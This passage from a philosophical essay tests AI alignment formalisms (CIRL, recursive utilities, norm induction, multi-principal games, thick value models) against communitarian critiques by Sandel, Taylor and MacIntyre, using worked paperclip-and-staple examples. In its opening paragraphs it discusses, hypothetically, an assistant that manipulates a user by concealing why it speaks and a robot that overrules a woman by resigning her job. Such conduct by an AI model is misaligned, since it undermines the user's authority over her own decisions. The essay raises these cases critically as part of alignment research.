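The second assistant is manipulating her, because its method depends on her not knowing why it spoke when it did. Neither Taylor nor Sandel proposes this dependence as a test of manipulation, but it fits what they say about dialogue. A person can struggle against what others want to see in her only if she can tell what that is. *On Being Known* adds, from psychoanalysis, that learning a truth about her own mind doesn't cure a patient until she makes it part of her thinking. So even an assistant that was right about the woman would have to do more than inform her, and she would have to do some of the work herself.

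There is a danger in giving up the assumption that a person knows her own ends best. In the bandit model, the robot can overrule her and pull the arm it thinks is right. This hardly matters when the choice is about a desk, but it would be a serious wrong if the robot resigned from her job for her because it had concluded that she secretly wanted to leave. CIRL makes overruling her harder to justify, because it assumes that she knows θ perfectly, so the robot can't know it better than she does. But her authority to decide doesn't have to rest on perfect knowledge. A good friend may realise before she does that she wants to leave, and would still let her decide whether to resign.

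An assistant that is open about its motives can still steer a person's thinking. The first assistant chose to count mentions of her sister. It could just as truthfully have counted her complaints about the community's rules and explained why, which would have led her to think about different things. She would be better protected if she also talked to people who had noticed other things about her.

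## Ends held by one person, and rewards that depend on other people

A woman may need her cousin and friends to help her work out what she wants, but the ends she arrives at could still be hers alone. In CIRL, ends always belong to one person, because θ belongs to one human. Sandel and Taylor both doubted that all ends are like this. Sandel thought a family or a nation could be the subject that has an end, and Taylor thought some goods exist only between people.

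An end can belong to one person and be about another. If a mother wants her daughter to recover, the end is the mother's even though it is about her daughter. It is less obvious that a choir's desire to sing a piece well can be divided into parts, one held by each singer.

### Is θ selfish?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers often try to align AI with self-regarding preferences, which are a person's judgments about what would be best for her alone. They cite the 2016 CIRL paper and Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) as examples.

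This is wrong as a claim about the definition of CIRL, because θ can include the neighbours' interests and could even give no weight to the human's own comfort. It doesn't fit Russell's book either. He writes Alice's utility as her own well-being plus Bob's well-being multiplied by how much she cares about Bob, with further terms for envy and pride. If Alice is a sadist, the multiplier is negative, and Russell thinks a machine should give no weight to that part of what she wants.

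The claim is fairer as a description of the examples. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip game, the world state records how many paperclips and staples the human owns. The humans in later assistance games want a house built, a desk arranged or a shopping list filled. A researcher who tests only on ends like these could easily assume that whoever holds θ is also the one who benefits. But an engineer could correct that by adding other people to the state, without changing the definition of the game.

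Sandel's objection still applies if θ is unselfish, because H would remain the same person if she stopped caring about the others. The same is true of a lifeboat volunteer in what Sandel called a sentimental community.

### Counting someone else's reward

A θ that mentions other people's welfare leaves it to the human to say what their welfare is. Researchers have also tried letting one person's reward depend directly on another's. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, call this a recursive utility. Person 1's utility is

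U₁ = (1 − k)R₁ + k(α₁₂R₂ + α₁₃R₃ + …)

where R₁ is what she gets for herself, R₂ and R₃ are what other people get for themselves, k is the share of her concern that goes to others, and each α, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to a particular person.

Suppose two people share an office and its supplies. Person 1 has θ = 0.9, so she mostly wants paperclips, and person 2 has θ = 0.1. Person 1 gives person 2's reward a weight of 0.3, so k = 0.3 and α₁₂ = 1. A paperclip is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 to her overall, and a staple is worth 0.34. She makes the same choices as a solitary person with θ = 0.66, so an assistant that watched her choose supplies for a year could not tell her from that person.

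The difference appears when person 2's θ changes. Suppose he takes a new job in the same office and his θ becomes 0.9. A paperclip is then worth 0.9 to person 1 overall. A supplier offers thirty staples for ten of the office's paperclips.

| | While person 2 has θ = 0.1 | After he changes to θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Gains 3.6 and accepts | Loses 6 and refuses |
| Solitary person with θ = 0.66 | Gains 3.6 and accepts | Gains 3.6 and accepts |

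An assistant that had learned "θ = 0.66" would go on accepting the trade for her, because it had predicted her earlier choices without understanding why she made them. The original menu of ninety staples, fifty of each or ninety paperclips would never have exposed the mistake, because person 1 prefers ninety paperclips whatever person 2 wants. An assistant that had learned her 0.9, her 0.3 and his θ would get the new case right, but it would also need another kind of evidence, such as how she chooses when only he is affected.

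This is an improvement for anyone who uses an assistant, but it does little to address Sandel's critique. Person 1's own θ is 0.9 both before and after her colleague changes. If she stopped caring about him, k would fall to zero and she would be the person she already was apart from him. The formula requires a value for R₁, which is what she would want if nobody else mattered to her. For a volunteer whose family has always crewed the lifeboat, it is hard to say what that would be.

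Making the concern mutual doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that person 2, whose θ is again 0.1, also gives person 1 a weight of 0.3, and that each now counts everything the other wants, including the other's concern for them. This loop converges because each pass through it counts for less, and person 1 ends up choosing like someone with θ of about 0.72. Russell's formula gives the same result with a caring number of 0.3. Both answers are still mixtures of 0.9 and 0.1, the values of θ the two people would have had if they had never met.

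### Where the weights come from

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues focus more on how a child comes to have such weights, and here their model is closer to the communitarians. The child learns principles for how much to value certain kinds of relationships, such as those with kin, members of her group, people who return favours, and people in general, rather than a separate α for everyone she might meet. She also has attachments to particular individuals that these principles don't explain.

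The learner starts with one attachment, to a caregiver, and adjusts her weights towards those of the people she values. Adopting her caregiver's weights leads her to value more people, and she then moves towards their weights too. In simulations with twenty caregivers and twenty learners, learners with strong attachments copied their caregivers, while those with weak attachments drifted towards the group average.

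Copying can't produce a value that nobody in the society holds, so the model also has learners reduce the mismatch between their principles and their feelings. For example, suppose a man gives no weight to people outside his group and then comes to love one of them, with a strength of 0.8. He knows three other outsiders and feels nothing for them. If a single weight has to cover all four, the weight that fits his feelings with the least squared error is their average, 0.2. Loving one outsider therefore leads him to give some weight to the other three. He could also remove the mismatch by loving her less, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge, and nothing in the model makes one response better than the other. Hatred narrows his concern through the same process.

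Some evidence from studies of people supports the general idea that others' concerns become our own. *Moral alchemy* (2017) reports two experiments on behaviours that someone's loved one cares about more than she does. Participants were more likely to expect third parties to see these behaviours as wrong, and rated them as more morally important, than when they considered the same behaviours outside a caring relationship. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) builds on the same theory of moral learning in a model for autonomous vehicles.

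The child in this model forms a bond first and gets her values from it, so at least part of MacIntyre's complaint about interests that come before social bonds does not apply to the model. But what counts as her own welfare is given from the start, and once she has learned the weights, they are hers in the same way that θ is H's. The model therefore describes someone who was formed socially but could still regard every one of her ties as separate from who she is, a case that Taylor's "Atomism" also left open.

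Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard recursive preferences as only a partial solution. They say that other people's influence on our preferences is sometimes "constitutive", and give the example of a parent's concern for a child's well-being. Sandel uses the word differently. In their example, the child's well-being is part of what the parent wants. Sandel would ask whether being this child's parent is part of who the parent is, which a recursive utility cannot represent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object instead that the formula takes everybody's preferences as given, so it provides no way to judge whether an influence on someone was good. This matters because some social norms are oppressive.

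### Norms as a cost

People also want things because of rules that belong to no one in particular. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, give each agent a base reward, which represents its individual desires, and subtract the expected cost of breaking the norms it thinks other agents follow:

adjusted reward = base reward − Σ (probability that the norm is in force × cost of breaking it)

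where the sum covers the norms that the agent's behaviour would break. Suppose that taking an apple from a neighbour's land is worth 1 to an agent, and that breaking a rule against it would cost 5. The agent takes the apple if it thinks the chance that there is such a rule is below 20%, and leaves it otherwise. It learns about the rule by watching. If the others keep walking past apples they could have eaten, a rule is the likely explanation.

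The test environment is a simulated orchard beside a river. Apples grow back more slowly when the river is dirty, so somebody has to clean it. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as a ban on taking apples from other agents' land and a duty for farmers to pay the cleaner. A newcomer considered 68 possible norms and became confident of most of the real ones within 300 steps. It was slow to infer the duty to pay, because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to do it and often failed. On average, only about a third of the norms it accepted were real. One false norm was a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% dirty, which it inferred because the river never got that dirty.

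The agents collected more total reward when the experienced ones followed the norms. In another experiment, agents died and newcomers replaced them. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties specific to one role often disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, because a newcomer had at most one or two agents to learn them from.

The formula treats a norm as a penalty on something the agent would otherwise have wanted. This is a plausible account of a farmer who pays the cleaner reluctantly. It works badly for a chess player, who doesn't experience the rule about how bishops move as a penalty to weigh against her desires. MacIntyre's internal goods, which depend on such rules, would have to appear in the base reward, but the base reward is supposed to be what an agent wants apart from the norms.

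The last experiment is more favourable to the communitarians. Three agents with no norms to learn from still converged on a shared set, because each inferred rules from the others' behaviour and then followed them. Many of these norms were useless, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call them "silly". Nobody could have predicted them from the agents' desires. They existed only because each agent believed that the others followed them, which is roughly how words get their meanings. So the model can produce a norm that belongs to a group. But it can't represent that norm as good for the group, since the only values in it are each agent's own rewards and the penalties that agent incurs for breaking rules.

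### Several humans and one robot

The 2016 paper suggests extending CIRL to a robot that serves a group of humans with competing objectives. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, did this four years later. Each of N humans has a private reward function, and the robot maximises

R* = W(R₁, …, R_N)

where W is a social welfare function, a rule for combining individual rewards into one. W can be their sum, for example, or the reward of whoever does worst.

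In the shared office, where the two people have θ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, both rules recommend the mixed batch. It is worth 50 to each person, while ninety staples are worth 9 to person 1 and 81 to person 2. But person 1 also cares about person 2, and the robot's designer has to decide whether that counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which leave out concern for others, from preferences about what is best all things considered. If the robot adds up the second kind, it uses 0.66 for person 1 and 0.1 for person 2. Ninety staples then score 30.6 + 81 = 111.6 against 100 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes only staples, even though person 1 still preferred the mixed batch after taking her colleague's wishes into account. Because she gives weight to his welfare and he gives none to hers, the sum counts his welfare 1.3 times and hers 0.7 times.

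Adding a second human also removes what made CIRL cooperative. A single human has no reason to mislead a robot that shares her reward, but one of two humans may gain by doing so. Suppose the robot asks two people for their θ and acts on the average. If their values are 0.9 and 0.2 and they answer honestly, the average is 0.55 and the robot makes fifty paperclips and fifty staples. If the first person claims that her θ is 1, the average rises to 0.6 and the robot makes ninety paperclips. Her reward rises by 31 and the other person's falls by 32.

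Fickinger and colleagues show that this is hard to prevent. They adapt a 1973 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Suppose the human demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards, and the robot's response to them involves no chance. Then each human can have a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if the robot can choose between just two outcomes or one human decides everything. The researchers also tested a robot that pools two people's routes across a small grid to infer a single reward. When the first person's aims overlapped with the second's, the second did best by taking the route she actually wanted. When the first wanted only something the second didn't care about, the best route the researchers found for the second was a misleading one that pulled the pooled average towards what she wanted.

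Their remedy is to have people show what they want through actions whose results they must live with, so that lying leaves them worse off. In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) have the humans work for their own benefit before the robot takes over. They describe a rule under which honesty is always each person's best strategy, even though no single person decides the outcome and there can be more than two outcomes. Later assistance games, such as the 2025 Minecraft experiments, have mostly gone back to one human.

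A group in these games is a list of members with private rewards. R* is the robot's objective and belongs to none of them, so it isn't the shared subject that Sandel had in mind. A modeller could get closer by giving all the humans one common reward, as CIRL already does for the human and the robot. But identical rewards mean only that people want the same thing. Passengers on a stopped train all want it to move, but each wants this separately. Taylor distinguishes convergent ends like these from ends that people hold in common, and a common reward function represents both in the same way.

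### Goods that exist between people

In "Irreducibly Social Goods" (1990), Taylor argues against the view that the value of any state of affairs depends only on how well off each individual is in it. He accepts that this view is right about most of what we call public goods. A dam protects a whole valley, and nobody could afford to build one alone, but it is good because it keeps individual houses dry. The dam is only a means to that benefit, so nobody would lose anything if something cheaper kept the water out instead.

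Taylor thinks people can value an elegant proof or a frank way of talking only if they have a language and practices in which such things make sense. We can't say what the benefit to each person is without referring to the culture, so we can't identify the benefit first and then discover that the culture causes it. If the proof and the way of talking are good, he argues, then so is the culture that makes them possible, and a culture doesn't belong to any individual. Friendship is a second kind of irreducibly social good, in which people's shared understanding that something matters is part of what makes it good.

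His point resembles a familiar problem in economics but is different from it. Suppose a town of a hundred people has its own language, and each resident has an assistant that could write her messages in the national language instead. Switching saves her effort worth 1 a year, but it makes the town's language slightly less useful, which lowers every resident's yearly reward, including hers, by 0.05. Each assistant counts only its own resident's reward, which rises by 0.95, so it switches. When all hundred have switched, each resident is worse off by 4. One robot that maximised the sum of their rewards would have kept the town's language. So far the language is like a dam, and a game with several humans deals with it well.

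Taylor's objection applies even when the sum gives the right result. If the residents would miss their language for its own sake, the modeller can give it a large value in each person's reward, and the robot will protect it. The modeller can count any social good this way, since R can depend on any feature of the world. A defender of the sum can also appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss. If the robot and all the people maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the robot prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then the robot's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. A good that made no difference to anybody's ranking of outcomes would get no weight.

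This seems right but incomplete. If all hundred residents, after thinking about it together, wanted the town to change languages, a robot that overruled them for the sake of the language would be hard to defend. But much depends on what the robot asked them. The same person can give opposite answers to "Which language should I use for your messages?" and "Which language should this town speak?", and she can decide only the first alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that even if people say they would enjoy an AI that reproduced copyrighted stories, their answers don't settle whether there should be one.

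The good of a friendship is hard to divide between the friends. Suppose Ann and Bea meet every week and each evening is worth 5 to each of them, so the sum is 10. The sum would also be 10 if each enjoyed the evenings but believed the other came out of duty. A modeller can add a bonus for both of them when each knows the other is glad to be there. The total is then higher when there is a friendship than when there isn't, which is enough for the robot to rank outcomes. But the total still consists of Ann's share and Bea's share, and neither share makes sense without the other. If Taylor is right, the two bonuses record one good twice.

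How a designer divides the good affects what an assistant will do. Suppose Ann's assistant starts writing her messages to Bea. It remembers Bea's birthday and asks about her mother's operation. Ann saves an hour a week and Bea enjoys the messages, so an assistant that tracked what each of them seemed to enjoy would record a gain for both. But both had understood the messages as a sign that Ann was thinking of Bea. Ann can decide by herself how to spend her hour, and perhaps even whether to stay friends with Bea, but not whether the messages will still mean the same thing.

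## Rankings without reasons, and models that represent values and roles

A reward function can record how much Ann and Bea enjoyed the messages Ann's assistant wrote, but not why. Taylor argued mainly against the claim that a person's ends differ only in strength. In a CIRL game this claim is true, because one end can affect another only by outweighing it.

Most research on aligning AI with human values makes a similar assumption. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024 for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 79% never defined or described what they meant by a value. These figures may be somewhat high for the whole field, because the sample came from papers that cite four influential works on training AI with human feedback.

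### Two people with the same θ

Suppose Ines and Paul each have θ = 0.8, so each values one paperclip as much as four staples. Ines trained as a wireworker. She thinks a clip should grip without marking the paper, and she would be ashamed to make bad ones. Paul has made paperclips for eleven years and would find it odd to stop.

When either of them makes two paperclips, the robot updates its belief about θ without considering why. It therefore forms the same belief about both and makes ninety paperclips for each.

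Now suppose good wire runs short and staples would make better use of what is left. An assistant that represents only θ will look for enough compensation, such as five staples for every clip given up. Paul may well accept, and after two weeks he will have a new habit. Ines is a strong evaluator in Taylor's sense, since she judges some of her desires unworthy. She may see the same offer as payment for shabby work, much as the soldier under fire would if offered a bonus for running away. A reason could change her mind, such as the fact that nobody could make a decent clip from the remaining wire.

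Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a preference as a "thin" concept because it only ranks one option above another. The ranking could reflect a disposition to choose one option, a greater liking for it, or a considered judgment that it is better. Paul's ranking is mostly a disposition and Ines's is a judgment, but θ = 0.8 represents both.

A defender of θ could reply that Ines and Paul have different reward functions, because they respond differently once the wire runs short, and that they look the same in the game only because it describes the world too coarsely. This is a fair reply, since it would be hard to say how two people differed if they would respond identically to every possible situation, including every argument anyone might put to them. But the robot has seen each of them make two paperclips, and it can't learn from that how they would respond to an argument.

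Strength can also fail as a measure when a person can't rank her options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country, where one risks severe poverty, and a secure life in a country without political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good. Improving one option slightly can reveal the difference. If the woman from the strict community valued her membership and the move equally, both at 12, a trivial rise in salary would settle the matter, but it probably won't if she can't compare the two lives.

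Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a model can represent such gaps if the single number is replaced with a list of numbers or a range. That wouldn't satisfy Taylor, because a person can have complete preferences and still make strong evaluations. The soldier may have no difficulty ranking courage above flight, but a model that records his ranking still leaves out that he thinks flight would be cowardly.

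### A craft and its products

The paperclip game also has trouble with MacIntyre's internal goods, which people can get only by taking part in a practice, because its reward counts nothing but clips and staples. Ninety clips from the robot are worth 72 to Ines whether she spends the day at her bench or watching the machine. (Bending paperclips is probably no more a practice in MacIntyre's sense than laying bricks is, so the clips have to stand for a wireworker's trade as a whole.)

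CIRL allows a partial repair, because its reward function can depend on the players' actions as well as the results. Suppose the robot can either make ninety clips by itself or prepare the wire so that Ines makes ten by hand while it makes sixty. Under the original formula, working alone is worth 90 × 0.8 = 72 and sharing the work is worth 70 × 0.8 = 56. If we add a bonus b for each clip Ines makes by hand, the robot should share the work when 56 + 10b > 72, that is, when b > 1.6.

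With b = 2, the shared work scores 76 and the robot leaves her something to do. But the robot could also build a jig that lets her make fifty clips by pulling a lever, and make twenty more itself. That scores 56 + 100 = 156. The designer can exclude the jig by redefining what counts as handmade, then add a measure of skill, then one of quality. Each correction brings in another standard that wireworkers already use, and someone who doesn't know the craft won't know which corrections to make.

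The standards also change, as MacIntyre expects in any practice. In ten years, Ines may see that what she now considers her best work was merely neat. A bonus that measures neatness would then reward her for ignoring what she has learned.

### Could a richer reward contain the reasons?

The usual reward function adds up a score for each state and action, so it can't easily express the wish to keep a promise unless the state includes a record of what the person promised. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a utility function over whole histories can express it directly, by giving higher scores to histories in which the person keeps the promise. The same method would work for Ines if the histories include what people say and think. We can then give a high score to histories in which she changes trades for a good reason and a low score to those in which somebody buys her off.

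This seems right, and it means that numbers can capture the choices a strong evaluator makes. Every difference between Ines and Paul that could affect what an assistant should do is also a difference between histories, and some function will score the histories accordingly.

But that function is hard to find. With 100 world states, a reward that depends only on the state needs 100 numbers. An unrestricted utility function needs a number for each possible history, and there are 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, histories of twenty steps. Watching what people do doesn't narrow this down much. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a person buys ten apples and then two oranges. A preference for apples could explain her behaviour, but so could a function that gives a score of one to exactly that sequence and presumably zero to any other. The second explanation fits just as well, yet it is useless for predicting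 what she will want tomorrow.

To rule out such functions, the robot needs assumptions about what kinds of things people value and why. So the reply shows that a utility function can represent reasons, but the modeller has to get those reasons from somewhere else. Once the histories describe Ines's reasons well enough, the utility function only has to score the histories.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single scale is adequate for many purposes, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing mathematics homework, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They also credit reward functions with being compact, which a list of 10⁴⁰ scores is not.

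### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to represent the reasons directly. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, they call for "thick models of value", which would record what a value means and how people justify it. The name comes partly from philosophers' use of "thick" for concepts, such as courage or honesty, that both describe and evaluate. Taylor's soldier uses one when he calls running away cowardly, and Edelman and colleagues cite Taylor's essay on human agency among their philosophical sources.

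One of their complaints about preferences is almost exactly the problem with Ines and Paul. Preferences mix a person's values with everything else that affects her choices, such as addiction, fashion and other people's pressure. A woman who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or her family is pushing her. Economists have tried to filter preferences, for instance by excluding choices people make while addicted. But somebody has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and the preferences alone don't determine that.

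Rankings also leave out people's reasons. People may value honesty because it makes trust possible, or look after their health so they can be there for their children. When a community argues about free speech, one side may appeal to the search for truth and the other to human dignity, and each can respond to the other's reasons. If we keep only the rankings, the two sides seem only to have different tastes.

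Edelman and colleagues also object that preference models turn social meanings into private gains. A concert audience applauds because that is how people show appreciation in a concert hall. A modeller who can use only rewards to explain the applause must either give each listener a reward for clapping or find some further benefit that clapping brings. The model of the orchard agents in the previous section has a similar problem, because those agents obeyed norms to avoid a penalty.

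They are nearly as critical of writing values down in plain language, which AI companies do when they instruct a model to be helpful. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the word "helpful" doesn't determine whether the model should give them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without the answers.

A thick model should be better at separating values from cravings and passing fads, and at representing values and norms that people share. It should also carry over better to new situations because it includes the reasons behind a value. Edelman and colleagues want to achieve this without deciding what people ought to value. They compare their approach to a grammar, which restricts how we build sentences but leaves us to decide what to say.

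### Values as habits of attention

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents the most developed example. Its method treats a value as an attentional policy, meaning the considerations a person attends to in choices that matter to her, excluding those that are only means to something else. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 325*), Edelman gives the example of hiring. A person reliably attends to certain things about a candidate, and that pattern of attention is her value. She might welcome a mentor who showed her something wiser to look for, whereas a person who simply prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate doesn't need a mentor for that choice.

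This does distinguish Ines, who has a value, from Paul, who has a habit. If we asked them what they attend to while they work, Ines would mention the curve of the wire and whether the clip marks the paper, and Paul might mention the radio. Edelman's test of whether a person would welcome a wiser version also fits Taylor well, because strong evaluators can be wrong about what is worthy and can learn.

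Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman used the idea to collect values from a group. A language model interviewed each participant about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model helped each participant move from a first answer to the considerations behind it, which went on a "values card". Participants then compared pairs of cards and judged whether someone who moved from one value to the other in that situation would become wiser. These judgments form a "moral graph", in which each link runs from one card to another that participants judged wiser in a particular context. An algorithm can use the links to find the values that the group as a whole considers wisest.

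The links record judgments of worth, so the graph is closer to strong evaluation than any reward function discussed so far. In principle, a value that few people start with can win because others recognise it as better than their own.

Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for a question about abortion. But the result measures whether people thought the process was fair, and they can think so without knowing whether the cards described their values accurately or whether a chatbot that followed the winning values would treat the girl well. Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical" and list as an open question whether values collected in this way can reliably guide an AI agent's behaviour in ways that users would endorse.

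It is also hard to tell whether the interviews uncovered participants' values or suggested them. Some participants began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they said they were considering whether the girl could consult trusted mentors and connect her choice to her own faith and conscience. Perhaps the first answer was a slogan and the interview uncovered a value behind it. Taylor would expect better words to change how people see their own concerns. But Edelman and colleagues warn that, after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to distinguish what a user really thinks from what she merely accepted at the AI's suggestion. The same doubt applies to an interview that a language model conducts.

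The format may also favour some values over others. A believer who thinks that scripture binds her could reasonably say that consulting mentors is a different answer from hers, rather than a clearer statement of it. Sandel made a similar complaint about the sabbath case, where he thought the court had mistaken a duty for a choice. Jim Rutt, the host of the show, asks Edelman how designers can write a grammar of values without smuggling in their own. Edelman replies that they can test whether it can express values people already hold and can't express things that nobody would call a value. The test is sensible, but its outcome depends on who chooses the examples. If nobody on the design team feels bound by scripture, the team may not notice that the grammar leaves out obedience.

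Researchers may not agree on which models are thick. Smart and colleagues rated 66% of the 94 papers as thin in their treatment of values and 3% as thick, but pairs of raters agreed on this question only 52.8% of the time. They took "thick" from anthropology, where it means describing a value within the life of a particular society. By that standard, a values card that omits everything about its author's church or town might be rather thin, even if it is well structured. Smart and colleagues also argue that recent work on "pluralistic" alignment, which tries to serve people with different values, is still based on the economic picture of individuals who maximise utility.

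### Aligning the assistant to its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its role rather than match anybody's preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, this means the ideal of a good assistant. They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When a company pays people to compare two chatbot answers, it typically asks which one follows the instructions better or is less harmful. The raters are judging how good each answer is as an assistant's answer, which may have little to do with what they would want for themselves.

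Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave society to decide what a good assistant is, but they make some suggestions. A good assistant doesn't presume to know a person's values, or assume that her preferences in one setting hold in another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It respects the values behind her requests and lets those values change without manipulating her. It also considers other people, and might refuse a request to harm them directly.

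An assistant like this would treat the woman from the strict community better than an assistant that puts a value on her membership and starts work on the lease. It wouldn't need to estimate m, because a good assistant doesn't optimise a decision its user is still struggling to understand.

The proposal resembles an argument in chapter 5 of *After Virtue*, where MacIntyre discusses what he calls functional concepts. If a watch keeps bad time and is too heavy to carry, it follows that it is a bad watch, because nobody understands what a watch is without knowing what it is for. In the same way, high yields and well-kept soil show that someone is a good farmer. MacIntyre thinks older moral traditions understood "human being" this way too. To be human was to fill certain roles, such as member of a family or citizen, each with its own purpose. Once philosophers began to think of the individual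 as existing before and apart from all her roles, they could no longer infer how she should live from facts about her.

"Assistant" is a functional concept. An assistant that books the wrong train and hides the mistake is a bad assistant, even if its user never finds out and is content. So Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the machine the kind of description that MacIntyre wanted for people, but they don't give one to the person it serves. She is the user, whose preferences the assistant still has to learn, and that role doesn't indicate whether she is also a wireworker or a member of a church. This may be reasonable, since a good lawyer can manage without a theory of who her client really is. But an assistant can't respect the values behind Ines's requests unless it can distinguish those values from her habits, and for that it needs something like a thick model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept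 this and suggest building richer models of human decision-making into the assistant.

The standards for the two kinds of role also have different sources. A farmer learns what good farming is from people who have farmed for generations. General-purpose AI assistants are only a few years old, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in them to negotiate the standards. This proposal is closer to Rawls than to MacIntyre, who distrusted accounts in which people settle their interests first and then agree on rules.

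So far there has been little negotiation. Smart and colleagues found that many of the papers they reviewed fall back on the standards popularized by the AI company Anthropic, that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many people rated the model's answers, and 91% didn't refer to any specific group whose values the model should follow. Some researchers have replaced human raters with other language models. Smart and colleagues direct these criticisms at preference-based training, but they are equally a problem for the view that the same training already aligns AI with the norms of a role, because it is unclear whose idea of a good assistant the models are learning.

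The norms of a role can also be bad. J, MacIntyre's railway official, ran his trains as the norms of his position required and took no interest in what they carried. An assistant that might refuse to harm people directly is an improvement on J, but it could still have helped him, because he only asked for a timetable.

The 2026 position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* suggests a different safeguard. It agrees that training towards a single target ignores the variety of human values. But rather than "a thick theory of the good", it favours a floor of properties that no AI system may violate, with room for different values above it. Edelman and colleagues could reply that they offer only a form for stating values, not a theory of the good. A floor might have stopped an assistant from drawing up J's timetable, if it had included the right property. It would be little help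 to Ines, because it would probably allow an assistant to take over all her wirework as well as one that left her the part she cares about.

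## Whether the extensions answer the objection or only represent it

A modeller can usually represent changing or socially dependent ends with a fixed reward function by treating whatever changes as part of the world, a technique called state augmentation. Defenders of reward functions can cite this as proof that an assistance game can accommodate a person with a history and ties to others, but critics can reply that the technique turns those ties into facts about her surroundings.

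### Turning a changing reward into a fixed one

Carroll and colleagues give an example, adapted from the video game Overcooked, in which θ changes as a human and a robot make onion soup. Each soup takes three onions and one plate and is worth 25 points. The human also gets θ for each onion she puts in a pot and 1 − θ for each plate she delivers. She comes to like whatever she does, so each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

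Suppose she starts at θ = 0, so she enjoys only the plates. Her first onion is worth 0 to her and moves θ to ½. The second is worth ½ and moves θ to ¾, so the third is worth ¾. We can rewrite this in four steps as a game with a fixed reward.

1. Add θ to the state, which used to describe only the kitchen, s. The new state is the pair (s, θ).
2. Add anything else that makes θ change. Nothing is missing here, because the next θ depends only on the present one and on what she does. If her sister's praise also made her like onions more, the state would need a record of the praise.
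3. Let the transition rule update θ along with the kitchen.
4. Write a single reward function, R*, that reads θ from the state. An onion is worth whatever θ is at that moment.

R* never changes, although its input does. The result is even an ordinary CIRL game, with her starting θ as the fixed parameter. Both players see every onion and plate, so she never learns anything about her later ends that she couldn't have worked out from her starting θ. (This would fail if θ also moved with moods that only she could feel.)

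The same steps work if her reward depends on her role, a colleague's θ or a norm, since each of these can go into the state. If it depends on her whole past, the state must include all of it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which studies tasks that no reward for single steps can express, sets aside history-based rewards and leaves open whether they would require a different state space. Carroll and colleagues prove that a large enough state space is always sufficient. Given any way of scoring complete sequences of states, actions and θs, they construct an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. Each of its states records everything so far, and the only reward comes at the end and equals the score of the whole sequence.

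The number of such records can grow quickly. Bob's game needs two augmented states if his rating of each video depends only on his θ at the time, but if the score can depend on everything that happened, there are 1,024 possible records after ten steps. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a more compact method, in which a finite-state machine tracks only the parts of the past that matter. Two states are enough to record whether a lifeboat volunteer owes the crew a turn on watch. But no finite-state machine can track, over an unlimited number of visits, whether a daughter has visited her mother as often as her mother has visited her.

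### What defenders and critics have to assume

Defenders can point out that the rewritten model includes the person's history and the people she is tied to, and that her reward depends on both. To conclude that the model contains an embedded self, they must also assume that a tie is nothing more than its effects on what she wants and does, which Sandel would deny. For example, a modeller can record that a volunteer's family has always crewed the lifeboat, and let that fact raise her reward for going out in a storm. The model then represents the family as something that affects her, but leaves open whether it is part of who she is.

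Economists have already had a version of this dispute. Davis (2005), in *Social Identity Strategies in Recent Economics*, examines a model by George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton in which a person's utility is

Uⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ, Iⱼ)

where aⱼ is what she does, a₋ⱼ is what others do, and Iⱼ is her self-image. Her self-image depends in turn on the social categories she belongs to, such as her gender, and on how well she fits the ideals that go with them. If she acts against those ideals she feels anxious, and she acts to reduce the anxiety.

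Davis objects that this model still treats the self as the utility function, which is separate from all the social identities it takes as inputs. In *Identity, Capabilities, and Changing Economics*, he calls the standard economic picture of the individual "socially unembedded". On his reading, Akerlof and Kranton have added society to the things a person cares about without changing the underlying conception of the person.

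State augmentation seems to strengthen this criticism. R* is the same for every cook, since an onion is always worth the value of θ in the state. Everything that distinguishes one cook from another now counts as part of her circumstances. Sandel made the same objection to Rawls's argument about fairness.

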